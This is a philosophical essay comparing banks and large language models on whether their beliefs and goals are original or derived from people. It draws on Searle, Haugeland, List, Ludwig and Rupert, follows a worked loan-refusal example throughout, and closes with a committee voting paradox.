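# How corporations and trained AI systems differ in the dispute over derived intentionality

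## What does it mean to say that a corporation's or a machine's intentionality is derived?

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of icebergs, which a person can have a belief about but which are not themselves about anything. The term comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century to name what distinguishes the mental from the physical. Intentionality is not limited to intending to act. Hopes, fears and perceptions also have it, and so, in some way, do sentences, maps and films.

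Sentences and maps get their aboutness from people. A sentence about Napoleon, for example, is about him because it belongs to a language that people use to talk about him. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived, and they call the aboutness of people's own thoughts original. People commonly describe corporations and computers as believing and wanting things. Critics object that people have supplied whatever a corporation's or a computer's states are about, so neither has any beliefs or goals of its own.

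### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

John Searle gives the best-known statement of the distinction in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he compares three remarks. One person says that she is thirsty, another says that his lawn is thirsty, and a third explains that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The thirsty woman has a real state directed at something, a desire to drink. The remark about the lawn is a figure of speech, since the lawn lacks water, which would make a person thirsty, but has no desire to drink. The French sentence literally means something, but it gets its meaning from the people who speak French, and the same string of letters could have meant something else or nothing.

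Searle calls the three intrinsic, as-if and derived. By "intrinsic" he means only that the state is the real thing and does not result from anyone's use of it or attitude towards it, so the word means the same as "original". Derived intentionality is a real kind of intentionality, but as-if intentionality, he insists, is not. This difference is easy to miss in arguments about companies and computers, where "it only borrows its beliefs" sounds like "it only behaves as though it had beliefs". The second complaint is much harsher, because it denies that the thing has any intentionality. Searle keeps the as-if category because without it everything would turn out to have a mind. We would have to say that a dropped stone wants to reach the centre of the earth and that water running downhill works out the easiest route.

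Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, uses the phrase "original intentionality" for one thing a computer might lack however cleverly it behaved. On this view, a computer's internal symbols, like smoke signals or writing, mean only what people say they mean. Haugeland does not endorse the objection. He reasons that, divine inspiration aside, original intentionality must depend on a thing's structure and its dispositions towards its surroundings. Unlike a book, which does not respond to what is written in it, a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when it met counter-evidence. Haugeland finds it hard to see what more could make the opinions its own.

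Searle (1980) had already rejected an answer of this type. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, he imagines a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with one another. The man follows them so well that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that the man would still understand nothing if the room were inside a robot, with some of the symbols coming from a camera and others driving the motors. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality. In his view, having the brain's causal powers would be enough, and he leaves it to science to find out whether other materials could have them.

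A simpler example that recurs in the recent literature is a thermometer that reads 22°C, which Keshet (2026) discusses in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. The reading is about the temperature because people designed the device and read it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet gives this as a case of derived intentionality, whereas Searle describes a thermostat, a similar device, as having only as-if intentionality. Both can be right, because the number on the display is notation, like the French sentence, while talk of a thermostat "perceiving" the cold is a metaphor, like the thirsty lawn. The same device can have derived meaning on its display and only as-if states inside.

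### One loan, refused twice

A bakery applies to a bank for a loan to open a second shop. The bank's three-member credit committee refuses, and its letter gives the reason that the bakery is unlikely to be able to repay. The owner takes the same file to another lender, which uses a trained AI system, here a large language model, to make such decisions. The model outputs a refusal with the same reason. Many people would say that the bank believes the bakery cannot repay and wants to avoid bad debts, and some would say the same of the model. "Refuse" here means only that an application is answered with a no and no money is lent, which leaves open whether the bank or the model believes or wants anything.

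When a bakery applies to a bank for a loan, a loan officer assembles the file and writes a recommendation. Under a credit policy the board adopted some years ago, the bank lends only if the borrower's income covers the repayments and the security covers the debt. The committee members read the file, argue and vote. One rule settles how their votes combine into a single result, and another makes that result the bank's decision. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List calls such arrangements a group's organisational structure. What the group does depends on what its members do, but only through that structure, so a member who voted to lend may still have to sign the letter refusing the loan. The bank then acts on the recorded result. It sets no funds aside, and the next officer who looks up the bakery finds the refusal on file.

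The language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Software splits the bakery's file into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. As Keshet explains, it may always pick the most likely token or draw at random from the more likely ones, and with random draws the same file can yield different answers on different runs. Models that write out reasoning before they answer produce that reasoning in the same way. Nobody wrote a rule about bakeries; the parameters got their values in training, when an automatic process adjusted them repeatedly to make the model better at predicting the next token of human-written text.

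Keshet's account of training ends at that point, and he writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of next-token prediction, but *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a later stage that does involve sampling. In that stage, developers refine the model by reinforcement learning, favouring outputs that score well on a model of what human raters prefer.

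Both lenders end by sending the bakery an English sentence, and nobody thinks that an English sentence has original intentionality, whoever sends it. People disagree about whether the model's sentence has even derived meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the most extreme position. It argues that meaningful speech requires at least an implicit intention to refer or to communicate, and that a language model cannot have one, so its outputs cannot inherit a meaning from the long history in which people used those words. Stone and Stojnić answer that a sound theory of human language, with its social conventions, already accounts for the output's ordinary meaning without requiring a mind behind it. Their argument seems stronger, because the bakery's owner can check the stated reason against her accounts and find it false, which is hard to explain if the sentence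 means nothing.

Their point is only about the words, however, and they explicitly set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar observation about Grindrod's proposal that a model's words have linguistic intentionality because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if Grindrod is right, nothing follows about mental states, and the overview finds no strong evidence that present systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them. So the objection has to concern the bank's judgement in one case and the model's internal states in the other, rather than the letter itself.

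Against the bank it runs:

1. A thing has beliefs and goals of its own only if some of its states have original intentionality.
2. Whatever any state of the bank is about, it is about that only because of people: the committee members, the board that wrote the policy, the legislators who made it possible for the bank to exist.
3. So no state of the bank has original intentionality.
4. So the bank has no beliefs or goals of its own.

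And against the model:

1. A thing has beliefs and goals of its own only if some of its states have original intentionality.
2. Whatever any state of the model is about, it is about that only because of people: the developers, the authors of the text on which they trained it, the users who read what comes out.
3. So no state of the model has original intentionality.
4. So the model has no beliefs or goals of its own.

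Keshet's claim about language models fits this form well. Critics of corporate agency sometimes go further. *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) holds that when people attribute intentions to a corporation, they are always attributing as-if intentionality. On that view, the bank has only as-if intentionality, like the lawn, rather than derived intentionality, like the French sentence.

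Both arguments are valid, so a defender has to reject a premise. They could reject the demand for original intentionality, as Dennett does, because he denies that even human beings have it. Otherwise, the defence depends on what "only because" means, and the phrase covers several quite different relations between a thing and the people around it.

### Four senses of "derived"

Searle wrote in 1980 that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program them, use them, feed them input and interpret their output. Some of these people, the programmers, finish their work before the machine starts, while those who interpret the output do so after it has stopped.

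In an example from Dennett and Haugeland, an American factory builds a drinks machine with a device that goes into a certain physical state whenever a US quarter drops in. Somebody ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness and metal as the quarter, so it puts the device into the same state. In America that state meant "quarter", and a quarter-balboa would have been a kind of slug. The owners in Panama treat the quarter-balboa as the genuine coin and the quarter as the error. Neither the mechanism nor the designers' original purpose has changed. Calling the state's meaning "derived" leaves open whether the new users have changed that meaning or the designers' purpose still determines it.

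The following classification of the senses of "derived" is provisional and meant for comparing the bank with the model. No author discussed here uses it.

Intentionality is derived through **dependence of origin** when a state gets its content from what its makers had in mind. Dennett and Haugeland report the common view that a representation gets its particular aboutness from the ideas and intentions of its creator. A shopping list that has sat unread in a drawer for years is still about milk.

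**Dependence on interpretation.** A state's intentionality is derived in this sense if the state has content only while others read or treat it as having that content. Keshet defines derived intentionality roughly as aboutness that outside agents, users or interpretive practices attribute to a system. For example, if walkers take a chance row of stones for an arrow, the row has that meaning only as long as they keep treating it as one.

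In **dependence on conferral**, a state has content because people with the authority to do so have assigned it a status or function. A cross on a ballot paper counts as a vote for a candidate because electoral law makes it one, even if no official ever reads it. A court appears to do something similar when it directs everyone to treat a company as having intended a result. The "prescriptive" attributions of intention in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* may be of this type.

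In **dependence of constitution**, a state is made up of the states of other minds, suitably arranged. List rejects the view that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers, board members or shareholders intend. But he grants that the relation of human beings to group agents, his term for organised collectives with beliefs and goals, is often constitutive, whereas their relation to AI systems is typically only causal.

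Each sense comes with a test, and each test applies to both refusals.

| Sense | Test question | The bank | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | If the makers had had something else in mind, and all else were the same, would the state be about something else? | Did the authors of the credit policy fix what the committee's judgement is about? | Did the developers, or the authors of the training text, fix what the model's internal states are about? |
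| Interpretation | If everyone stopped reading the state that way, would it lose its content? | If staff, customers and courts no longer took the bank to have judged the bakery a bad risk, would it still have done so? | If nobody ever read the output, would anything in the model still be about the bakery's finances? |
| Conferral | Could an authority change the content by declaration alone? | Could a new statute or a board resolution change what the bank had concluded about the bakery? | Could a regulation or a contract change what the model's states represent? |
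| Constitution | Is there anything to the state beyond the states of other minds and their arrangement? | Without the members' opinions and votes, is any judgement left? | Without any human attitude at the moment of refusal, is any state left? |

We ask the question four times because the answers may differ. The tests are also harder to apply to the bank than to the model. We can imagine the model's computation continuing after every reader is gone. But the people who interpret the bank's decisions include the people who make them, so if all of them stopped treating the committee's vote as a decision, there might be no committee left to ask about.

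### Searle's link to consciousness

Searle has another reason, unrelated to borrowing, for restricting original intentionality. Under his connection principle, a state can be intentional only if it is conscious or is the sort of state that could be.

Searle's argument begins from what he calls aspectual shape: people think of things under some aspects and not others. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff, and the difference matters to him. His behaviour cannot constitute this difference, since whatever he does to get water he also does to get H₂O. Nor can facts about his neurons, described simply as neurons. Yet a man in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, even though only neural activity is going on in his head. Searle argues that this belief has its particular shape because the sleeping brain can cause a conscious thought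 with that shape. Illness or repression may block this ability, but a brain state that lacks it altogether is merely physiological and not an unconscious belief.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, reply that Searle offers no positive account of the link between intentionality and potential consciousness. They say he chooses potential consciousness only because he can think of nothing else that would set original intentionality apart, and that he gives no reason to prefer it to some unrelated property. They also question what the principle claims. If it claims that each unconscious state could itself have been conscious, it is doubtful, because becoming conscious changes what a state does. A word on the tip of the tongue has quite different effects from a word remembered, and it may not be the same state once it is remembered. If the principle claims only that a creature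 with no conscious states can have no intentional ones, Fodor and Lepore find it plausible on its face, but they think it doesn't count against the psychologists Searle is attacking, who study creatures that are conscious at least some of the time.

The weaker claim is still a problem for anyone who defends original intentionality in corporations or AI systems, because nobody has shown that a bank or a language model has phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. The puzzle about words on the tip of the tongue doesn't help such a defender. A more useful objection is that nobody has explained the link between consciousness and intentionality, and Searle's critics have good reason to press it.

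The consciousness requirement is separate from the four tests because it concerns whether a state could become conscious, while the tests concern where its content comes from or what keeps it in place. If a creature that nobody made or interprets found its way to water but had never felt anything, it would have borrowed nothing, yet Searle would still deny that it had beliefs. Engineers might also build a conscious being and choose its first beliefs, which would then originate with the engineers but easily satisfy the connection principle. Haugeland also lists consciousness and original intentionality as different things that a critic might say computers lack.

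### Having intentionality and being responsible

Much of the literature that compares corporations with AI systems is about blame. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporate moral responsibility is the wrong model for the moral responsibility of AI agents. Keshet concludes that language models are not responsible for anything. He reasons that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself, that such an agent needs both original intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own, and that language models have neither.

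If responsibility requires intentionality, then a thing without intentionality is not responsible, but a thing that is not responsible may still have intentionality. Searle finds it natural to credit dogs with beliefs and desires, partly because their behaviour makes no sense without them and partly because their bodies are so like ours. Yet a dog that steals a loaf from a bakery is not a wrongdoer. On Keshet's own premises, a model could have original intentionality and still not be responsible, because it lacked the capacity to take its actions as its own. List, who is far more willing to count corporations and machines as agents, also holds that an intentional agent needs only representations, goals and the ability to act on them, and that a moral agent needs more.

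So when the bakery's owner asks who must answer for an unfair refusal, she is asking about responsibility. Whether anything in the bank or the model is about her ability to repay is a separate question. She could answer yes for both lenders and still hold only their managers accountable. Arguments about blame bear on derived intentionality when they rest on a premise about intentionality, as Keshet's does. *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* makes one claim about intentionality, that corporate intentions are always as-if, and one about responsibility, that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a corporation does. The second claim could be true even of a bank that had beliefs of its own.

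## Why might one verdict have to cover both corporations and AI systems?

The objections to the bank and to the model have the same four steps and differ only in the people they name, so a defender might hope to answer both at once. The parity argument is that if the bank and the model meet the same conditions for having beliefs and goals, anyone who grants that the bank has beliefs and goals should grant that the model does too. List gives the strongest version of this argument.

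### Three conditions and an argument from explanation

For List, an intentional agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It can also act on its surroundings based on these states. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen meets all three conditions. The conditions include nothing about what the states are made of, where they came from or whether it feels like anything to have them.

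The bank seems to qualify because its recorded finding about the bakery works like a belief, its policy of avoiding bad debts works like a goal, and it acts on both when it refuses the loan. The model's states are harder to identify. For it to qualify, something in the computation would have to represent the bakery's finances, something else would have to serve as a goal, such as carrying out the lender's instructions, and the refusal would have to depend on both.

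It might still be only a convenient way of talking to say that the bank has such states. List's reply is an argument from explanatory indispensability:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain how a thing behaves without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.
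3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

List uses examples from social science to support the claim about collectives. Economists apply models of rational choice to firms, and scholars of international relations apply them to states, as when they treat the Cold War as a game between two players. He remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. To move from explanation to reality, he applies a general policy about what exists. If our explanations require something, we take it to be real unless we find special reasons for doubt, as we do with gravity and electromagnetic fields in physics. The argument doesn't cover every collection of people. We gain nothing by ascribing beliefs to the group of pedestrians now on a street, and when workers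 strike, the agents are still the individual workers.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes the explanatory case for AI systems directly. We can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, as a series of logical operations or as running an application, and software engineers need the higher-level descriptions. Similarly, he argues, we may understand an AI system better through its "beliefs" and "goals" than through its algorithm. To find the right level, he asks which state makes the difference to an action. Suppose List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention he would not have raised it, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances he still would have. The exact state of his neurons is too detailed to explain the vote in this way. By the same test, if the model refuses the loan when it represents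 the bakery as a bad risk and not otherwise, whatever exact numbers encode that representation, then it refuses because of that representation.

In his earlier paper, List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with hardware that is "social rather than electronic". He draws on Rohit Parikh's idea of "social software", meaning procedures, such as voting systems, that we can understand as computations carried out by a society. He also relies on functionalism, the view that something is a belief because of the job it does, so different materials can realise one. On List's account, the credit committee's voting rule is part of a program that the members help to run.

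Dennett reaches a similar result more directly. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards a thing when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He counts anything we can usefully and extensively predict in this way as an intentional system. List calls this view interpretivist, and reports that the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen defends group agency on interpretivist grounds. List prefers a realist view, on which successful interpretation is only evidence that a thing meets the three conditions. He compares successful interpretation to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

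This disagreement affects the charge that corporations and AI systems have only borrowed intentionality. If being an agent just means being interpretable as one, a critic can say that the bank's beliefs and the model's both come from their interpreters. An interpretivist could answer that a thing can be interpretable even if nobody interprets it. List doesn't need that answer, because on his view intentional states exist and affect what the thing does whether or not anyone interprets it.

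### Earlier arguments from companies to machines

Legal writers argued from companies to machines long before List. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asks whether a program could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. American law already allows corporations to do this, so a trustee need not be a human being. Solum answers the objection that a program cannot deserve punishment by noting that it is far from certain that a corporation can, yet corporations are subject to criminal law. Being human has been neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, point out that legal systems have recognised ships, temples and idols as persons, while Roman law did not recognise slaves.

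Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, asks whether the growing intelligence of machines makes them subject to legal control like any other legal entity. In a later book, which Bhargava and Velasquez quote, he argues more bluntly that the law has already decided in favour of corporations, which are abstract, and that AI systems simulate human attributes much better than corporations do, so "it would be unreasonable to decide otherwise" about AI systems. The argument is still in use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects that lawyers could build a case for AI personhood on the existing rights of business corporations, because law develops by analogy.

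However, the precedent is weak evidence about beliefs and goals. Solum himself notes that a corporate trustee has human directors, and that a corporation's rights may only stand in for the rights of human beings. For example, shareholders lose when a government takes their company's property. He concludes that corporate rights lend no positive support to constitutional rights for AI systems.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a report on someone's state of mind. In one well-known American case, a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but the court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations, which in Gervais and Nay's view have no minds. If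 a court can find intent without finding a mental state, a finding of intent is poor evidence that a mental state existed. The precedent can support equal legal treatment for corporations and AI systems, but it leaves open whether either has real beliefs.

Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, comes closer to List's argument. She takes her basic account of agency from a book by List and Philip Pettit, and argues that artificial agents can in principle meet every condition on which we grant rights to group agents. If they do, she argues, it would be inconsistent to recognise such rights for group agents and deny them to artificial ones. Laukyte thought that List and Pettit seemed to reject this parallel, because they contrast a very simple robot with a fully developed group agent. List has since endorsed the parallel, and points out that the robot was the book's motivating example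 of an agent.

Laukyte considers two differences that might undermine the comparison between groups and artificial agents. The first is that groups have members and artificial agents generally do not. She replies that a group's agency is not the sum of its members' agency, so a machine's lack of members need not stop it from being an agent. The second is that a group has some autonomy because its attitudes depend on its members' attitudes in ways too complicated to trace, whereas a machine gets its autonomy from its designers and extends it by learning. She replies that machines' present limits are technological and that technology can improve.

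These replies may be enough for her argument for rights, but they rely on a thin notion of agency. She imagines a thermostat that registers 15°C and is set to 25°C but brings the temperature to 10°C, and says that we could not take it to be a rational agent. In a note she adds that the example is meant to show only that we can explain an agent's actions as if it were rational, without saying that it has actual intentions. In Searle's terms, this puts the bank and the model on a par in as-if intentionality. A critic who says that neither has any real beliefs could accept all of it.

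### What the premises establish

List's argument is about real states, so more depends on whether its premises are true. The claim that we cannot do without corporate agency looks doubtful for a single refusal. We could explain the letter to the bakery by the loan officer's recommendation, the credit policy and three votes, without mentioning anything the bank believes. It is more plausible over a longer period. If all three committee members leave and their successors keep refusing similar applications, an explanation in terms of individuals has to be replaced with one about the new people, but we can still explain the refusals by saying that the bank wants to avoid bad debts.

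Critics doubt that language models have states stable enough to explain anything. They call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that their outputs merely fit their inputs statistically, and note that a model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts. In his paper on free will, List replies with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann. An accurate representation of the world makes text easier to predict, so training a system only to predict text could still produce beliefs as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical matter. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and times.

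Those findings concern representations, but List's conditions also require goals. Gervais and Nay offer some evidence of goals from two experiments on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They report evidence that the agents kept to an objective through a series of failures and found negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. We have less reason to attribute goals to a model that reads one loan file, answers and stops, so the parity between a bank and an AI system is clearer when the system is an agent that works towards an objective for hours. List similarly restricts his claim, leaving aside simple devices such as floor-cleaning robots.

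A greater difficulty is that something can be indispensable to an explanation and still be derived. We can't explain why a ten-pound note circulates, when a well-printed leaflet of the same size does not, without mentioning that the note is worth ten pounds. List's principle correctly implies that this value is real. But the note has it only because an authority issued the note as money and people accept it. The bank's belief about the bakery could likewise explain what the bank does while owing its content entirely to people.

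The argument answers the charge that corporate beliefs are merely as-if. We can explain everything a "thirsty" lawn does by saying that it lacks water, so we never need to say that it wants a drink. If we need the bank's beliefs to explain what it does, they are not like the lawn's thirst. They could still be real but derived, like the meaning of the French sentence. List's realism also helps answer the worry that the beliefs depend on interpretation, because it makes the states independent of anyone's stance. It doesn't settle whether their content depends on what the makers had in mind, on an authority conferring it, or on the states of other minds.

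Other critics would reject the three conditions themselves. Searle's man in the Chinese room gives all the right answers without understanding any of them, and someone persuaded by the example will say that List has only described what it takes to act like an agent. List borrows Dennett's reply that human beings also consist of mindless parts, their cells, so a mechanical make-up cannot by itself rule out agency. That reply works against someone who dismisses a system as just an algorithm, but less well against Searle, who accepts that intentionality comes from a physical organ and denies only that running a program is enough to produce it.

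Solum predicts that judges and juries would have little patience with Searle's argument. He expects them to be sceptical of a machine's claim to understand, more so than of the same claim from a humanoid extraterrestrial, but thinks everyday dealings with machines that seemed to understand might persuade them. He may well be right about courts, but a jury's impatience is no reason to think that Searle is wrong.

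### The argument in reverse

Defenders argue from parity that if a bank has beliefs, so does an AI model that meets the same conditions. The argument works equally well in reverse, so anyone who is certain that such a model has no beliefs must conclude that the bank has none either.

If following rules for matching symbols is not enough for understanding, however good the answers, as Searle's example is meant to show, then following a voting rule should not be enough either, however sensible the decisions. The bank's defender will probably reply that the committee members, unlike the man in the room, understand what they are deciding. They do, but List's three conditions don't mention such understanding, so this reply adds a condition that the model might fail. Some philosophers accept a negative verdict on both, at least about moral responsibility. List cites Hakli and Mäkelä, who deny that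 either robots or collectives have it.

Treating corporations and AI systems alike doesn't settle whether both have wants or neither does. People will go by whichever judgement they are surer of, and many are comfortable saying that a bank wants to avoid bad debts but not that a model wants anything. To keep both attitudes, they have to find a relevant difference between banks and models.

### What would break parity

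Most differences between corporations and AI systems don't affect whether they should get the same verdict. A difference can justify different verdicts only if it affects whether one of them meets a condition for intentionality, or if it changes the answer to one of the four tests for derived intentionality. Even then, the verdict may stay the same. Suppose the bank's states are derived because they consist of its members' states, and the model's are derived because its developers fixed what those states are about. Both would then have derived intentionality, though for different reasons.

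The bank consists largely of people, while the model runs on silicon chips. If the second lender's chips failed, it could hire an enormous staff of clerks to do the model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, each multiplying and adding numbers without knowing what they were for. The work would take far longer, but the clerks would reach the same refusal through the same intermediate results. The developers and the training text would have contributed the same as before. The clerks have minds, but they have no opinion about the bakery from which the refusal could derive its meaning. So replacing silicon with people changes none of the answers. Searle could object that material matters because intentionality requires the causal powers of a brain. But nothing suggests that the office as a whole has those powers any more than the chips do, so he would have no reason to treat the two differently.

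The credit committee is a different case, because its members do have opinions about whether the bakery can repay. *People and Persons*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, expresses doubt that AI systems should be legal persons, partly because corporations, unlike AI, consist at least in part of living human beings. The clerks show that this difference is irrelevant if it is only about material. It could matter if it is about minds, because the bank's judgement may consist of its members' judgements, while no one's opinion need play that part in the model's refusal. List accepts a contrast of this kind, but it is less clear whether the contrast favours the bank or the model. A critic of corporations can say that a judgement made up of the members' judgements is not the bank's own, and a defender can say that the members give the bank an understanding that the model lacks.

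## Does being made of people mean that a corporation only borrows its members' attitudes?

A critic can say that the judgement about the bakery belongs to the three committee members and that the bank merely puts its name on it. The same complaint doesn't fit the model, because the people who built it and wrote the text that shaped it are causes of the model, not parts of it.

### Parts and causes

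In a footnote, List answers a referee who noted that formal results support the claim that a group's agency does not reduce to its members' agency, while nothing similar supports the claim that an AI system's agency does not reduce to anyone's. List replies that only groups need such results. A group's attitudes plausibly supervene on its members' attitudes, which means that the group's cannot differ unless the members' do. That raises the worry that the group's attitudes are nothing more than the members'. List sees no reason to think that an AI system's attitudes supervene on any human's. At most, human attitudes influence them causally, so the worry doesn't arise.

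If two of the three committee members had voted the other way, the bank would have approved the loan. Under the bank's rules, two votes in favour are an approval, so the approval would not have been a later effect of the votes. The decision cannot differ unless the members' votes or the rules differ.

Now suppose that on the morning of the application all the model's developers had decided that lenders are too hard on bakeries. The model would have worked as before, because the developers' opinions could affect it only by changing its parameters or instructions, and they had changed neither. The model's answer can also vary while every human attitude stays the same, because the software may pick tokens at random. Training usually starts from random numbers too, so the same developers, with the same text and aims, could have ended up with different parameters. List compares an AI system's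 designers to parents, who do much to shape their child, although the adult child is a separate agent.

The claim about groups is less secure than List's footnote suggests. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, argues that a group's attitudes usually depend on more than its members' attitudes. He imagines that George remembers "the categorical something-or-other" and Martha remembers "the something-or-other imperative". Only the pair remembers the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, and what their memory is about depends on experts to whom neither of them separately defers. Epstein admits that such cases are not yet developed enough to be conclusive. He also thinks that corporations are better understood as hybrids, whose parts include equipment and other material things as well as people. We should expect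 a hybrid's attitudes to depend on more than what people think.

If Epstein is right, the bank's judgement may consist partly of its files and software. This does little to show that the judgement is the bank's own, since the files are about the bakery only because people wrote them. But deferring to experts doesn't make a state derived in a sense that separates banks from people. A patient who knows little about arthritis can still have beliefs about it, and those beliefs are her own. The critic can give up the claim that the bank's judgement consists wholly of its members' attitudes and still say that the judgement gets its subject matter from them.

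### People acting in roles

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig's *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) begins with the feature that makes a corporation look most independent of its people, which is that it seems to keep its goals and beliefs as one wave of employees replaces another. Ludwig explains this without giving the corporation a mind. A thing has a status function when, like a banknote, it can do its job only because people accept it as having that job. Ludwig calls a job such as loan officer a status role, which is a special type of status function. Unlike a banknote, a loan officer performs her function partly by acting intentionally in her role, and when she leaves, her successor does the same.

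On this account, the bank keeps its character because people go on accepting the same pattern of roles, and whoever occupies a role supplies the agency. Ludwig holds that, strictly speaking, only individuals act. He can grant that the bank refused the loan, provided this means that certain people did something in their official capacities.

Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agents with List, objects to views of this sort in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). He rejects three ways of treating group agents as fictions. The first is to take talk of a group's agency as a metaphor. The second is to attribute the agency primarily to particular individuals, which is close to Ludwig's position. The third is to hold that our theory of the social world can do without group agents. This last view is the most direct threat to List, whose case for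 corporate agents is that we need them to explain what corporations do.

### Whether the bank's belief explains anything

Rupert (2014), in *Against Group Cognitive States*, starts from the principle that a group's mental states, if it has any, must help to explain something. His example is the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". Suppose the company hires Sally, who receives a letter of offer, a key to an office and regular payments from an account in Microsoft's name. Members of a hiring committee voted for her, people in human resources passed messages to one another, and someone sent the letter. Their thoughts and actions, and the physical things they handled, seem to explain everything that happened to Sally, so Rupert finds it gratuitous to add an intention of Microsoft's own.

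His argument has two premises:

1. If nobody can show that group cognitive states do explanatory work of their own, and we have no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.
2. Nobody has shown this, and we have no independent reason.

He regards the matter as empirical and allows that new evidence could change the answer. He also allows that the sentence about Microsoft may be true. "The average American family consists of 3.14 persons" was roughly true at the time of the 2000 census, though no family contained 3.14 people. Similarly, the committee members' beliefs could make the sentence "the bank believes the bakery can't repay" true without the bank having a belief of its own.

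An obvious objection is that this reasoning would eliminate human minds too. Goldstone and Gureckis, whom Rupert quotes, point out that neurons could in principle explain everything a person does, so a person's beliefs would be as unnecessary as Microsoft's. Rupert replies first that each of us has first-person evidence of having thoughts, even if we are often wrong about the details. His second reply, on which he puts more weight, is that eliminating something within a domain differs from eliminating the whole domain. Once psychology has given us reason to think beliefs exist, we should not posit more of them than we need. Dropping beliefs altogether and talking only about neurons is a much bigger step, because psychology describes patterns in behaviour that have no natural description in terms of neurons.

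This distinction also explains why Rupert's argument doesn't work against the model. A critic using it would have to find other beliefs that explain the refusal. The developers had never heard of the bakery. Staff at the second lender chose the model and wrote its instructions, which explains why it gave an answer and what it was supposed to consider, but none of them had concluded that this bakery was a bad risk. The model's arithmetic does explain the refusal completely, but arithmetic is to the model roughly what neurons are to a person. A critic who prefers that explanation is eliminating a whole domain, and needs a different argument.

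Ludwig's analysis doesn't apply to the model either, because nobody occupies a role inside it. It does apply to the second lender, a company whose staff occupy roles. In a note, Rupert sketches another argument against groups. A person warns the police by flipping a light switch, and flips the switch by reaching for it, but she doesn't reach for it by performing any further intentional action. A group has no such basic actions of its own, because everything it does consists of what individuals do. The model's computation of its next token doesn't consist of anyone's intentional actions.

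So these arguments count against the bank but not against the model, though that gives us no reason to think that the model has beliefs. Nobody can offer first-person evidence that it does, so the case for its beliefs has to rest on patterns in its behavior and on what researchers find inside it. Rupert's argument might also apply to an AI system built from several agents, if each agent had beliefs of its own.

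### A vote on two premises

Defenders of corporate attitudes reply that one thing can supervene on others without being reducible to them. Suppose a café applies next, and the bank lends whenever an applicant meets both conditions of its credit policy. The three committee members, here named Ames, Brandt and Costa, think as follows:

| | Does income cover the repayments? | Does the security cover the debt? | Should the bank lend? |
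|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brandt | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for lending and still rejects the loan. To avoid contradicting itself, the committee could vote only on the two conditions and let the policy determine whether to lend. The bank would then lend to the café, although two of the three members think it should not. If the policy had a third condition and each member doubted a different one, the bank would lend even though all three members thought it should not.

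Now suppose Costa changes his mind about both conditions, so that he accepts the income and doubts the security. He still opposes the loan, so the members are still one for and two against. But a majority now thinks the security is inadequate, so the bank refuses. The bank's decisions are opposite in the two cases even though the members' opinions about lending are the same, so we cannot work out the bank's attitude to lending from theirs.

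List appeals to formal results that generalise the example. They indicate that a group may be able to form rational attitudes only if its attitude to each proposition is not simply a function of its members' attitudes to that proposition, such as the majority view. He calls the relation between the group's attitudes and its members' attitudes "holistic". Given the voting rule, the members' attitudes to all the propositions together still determine what the group thinks.

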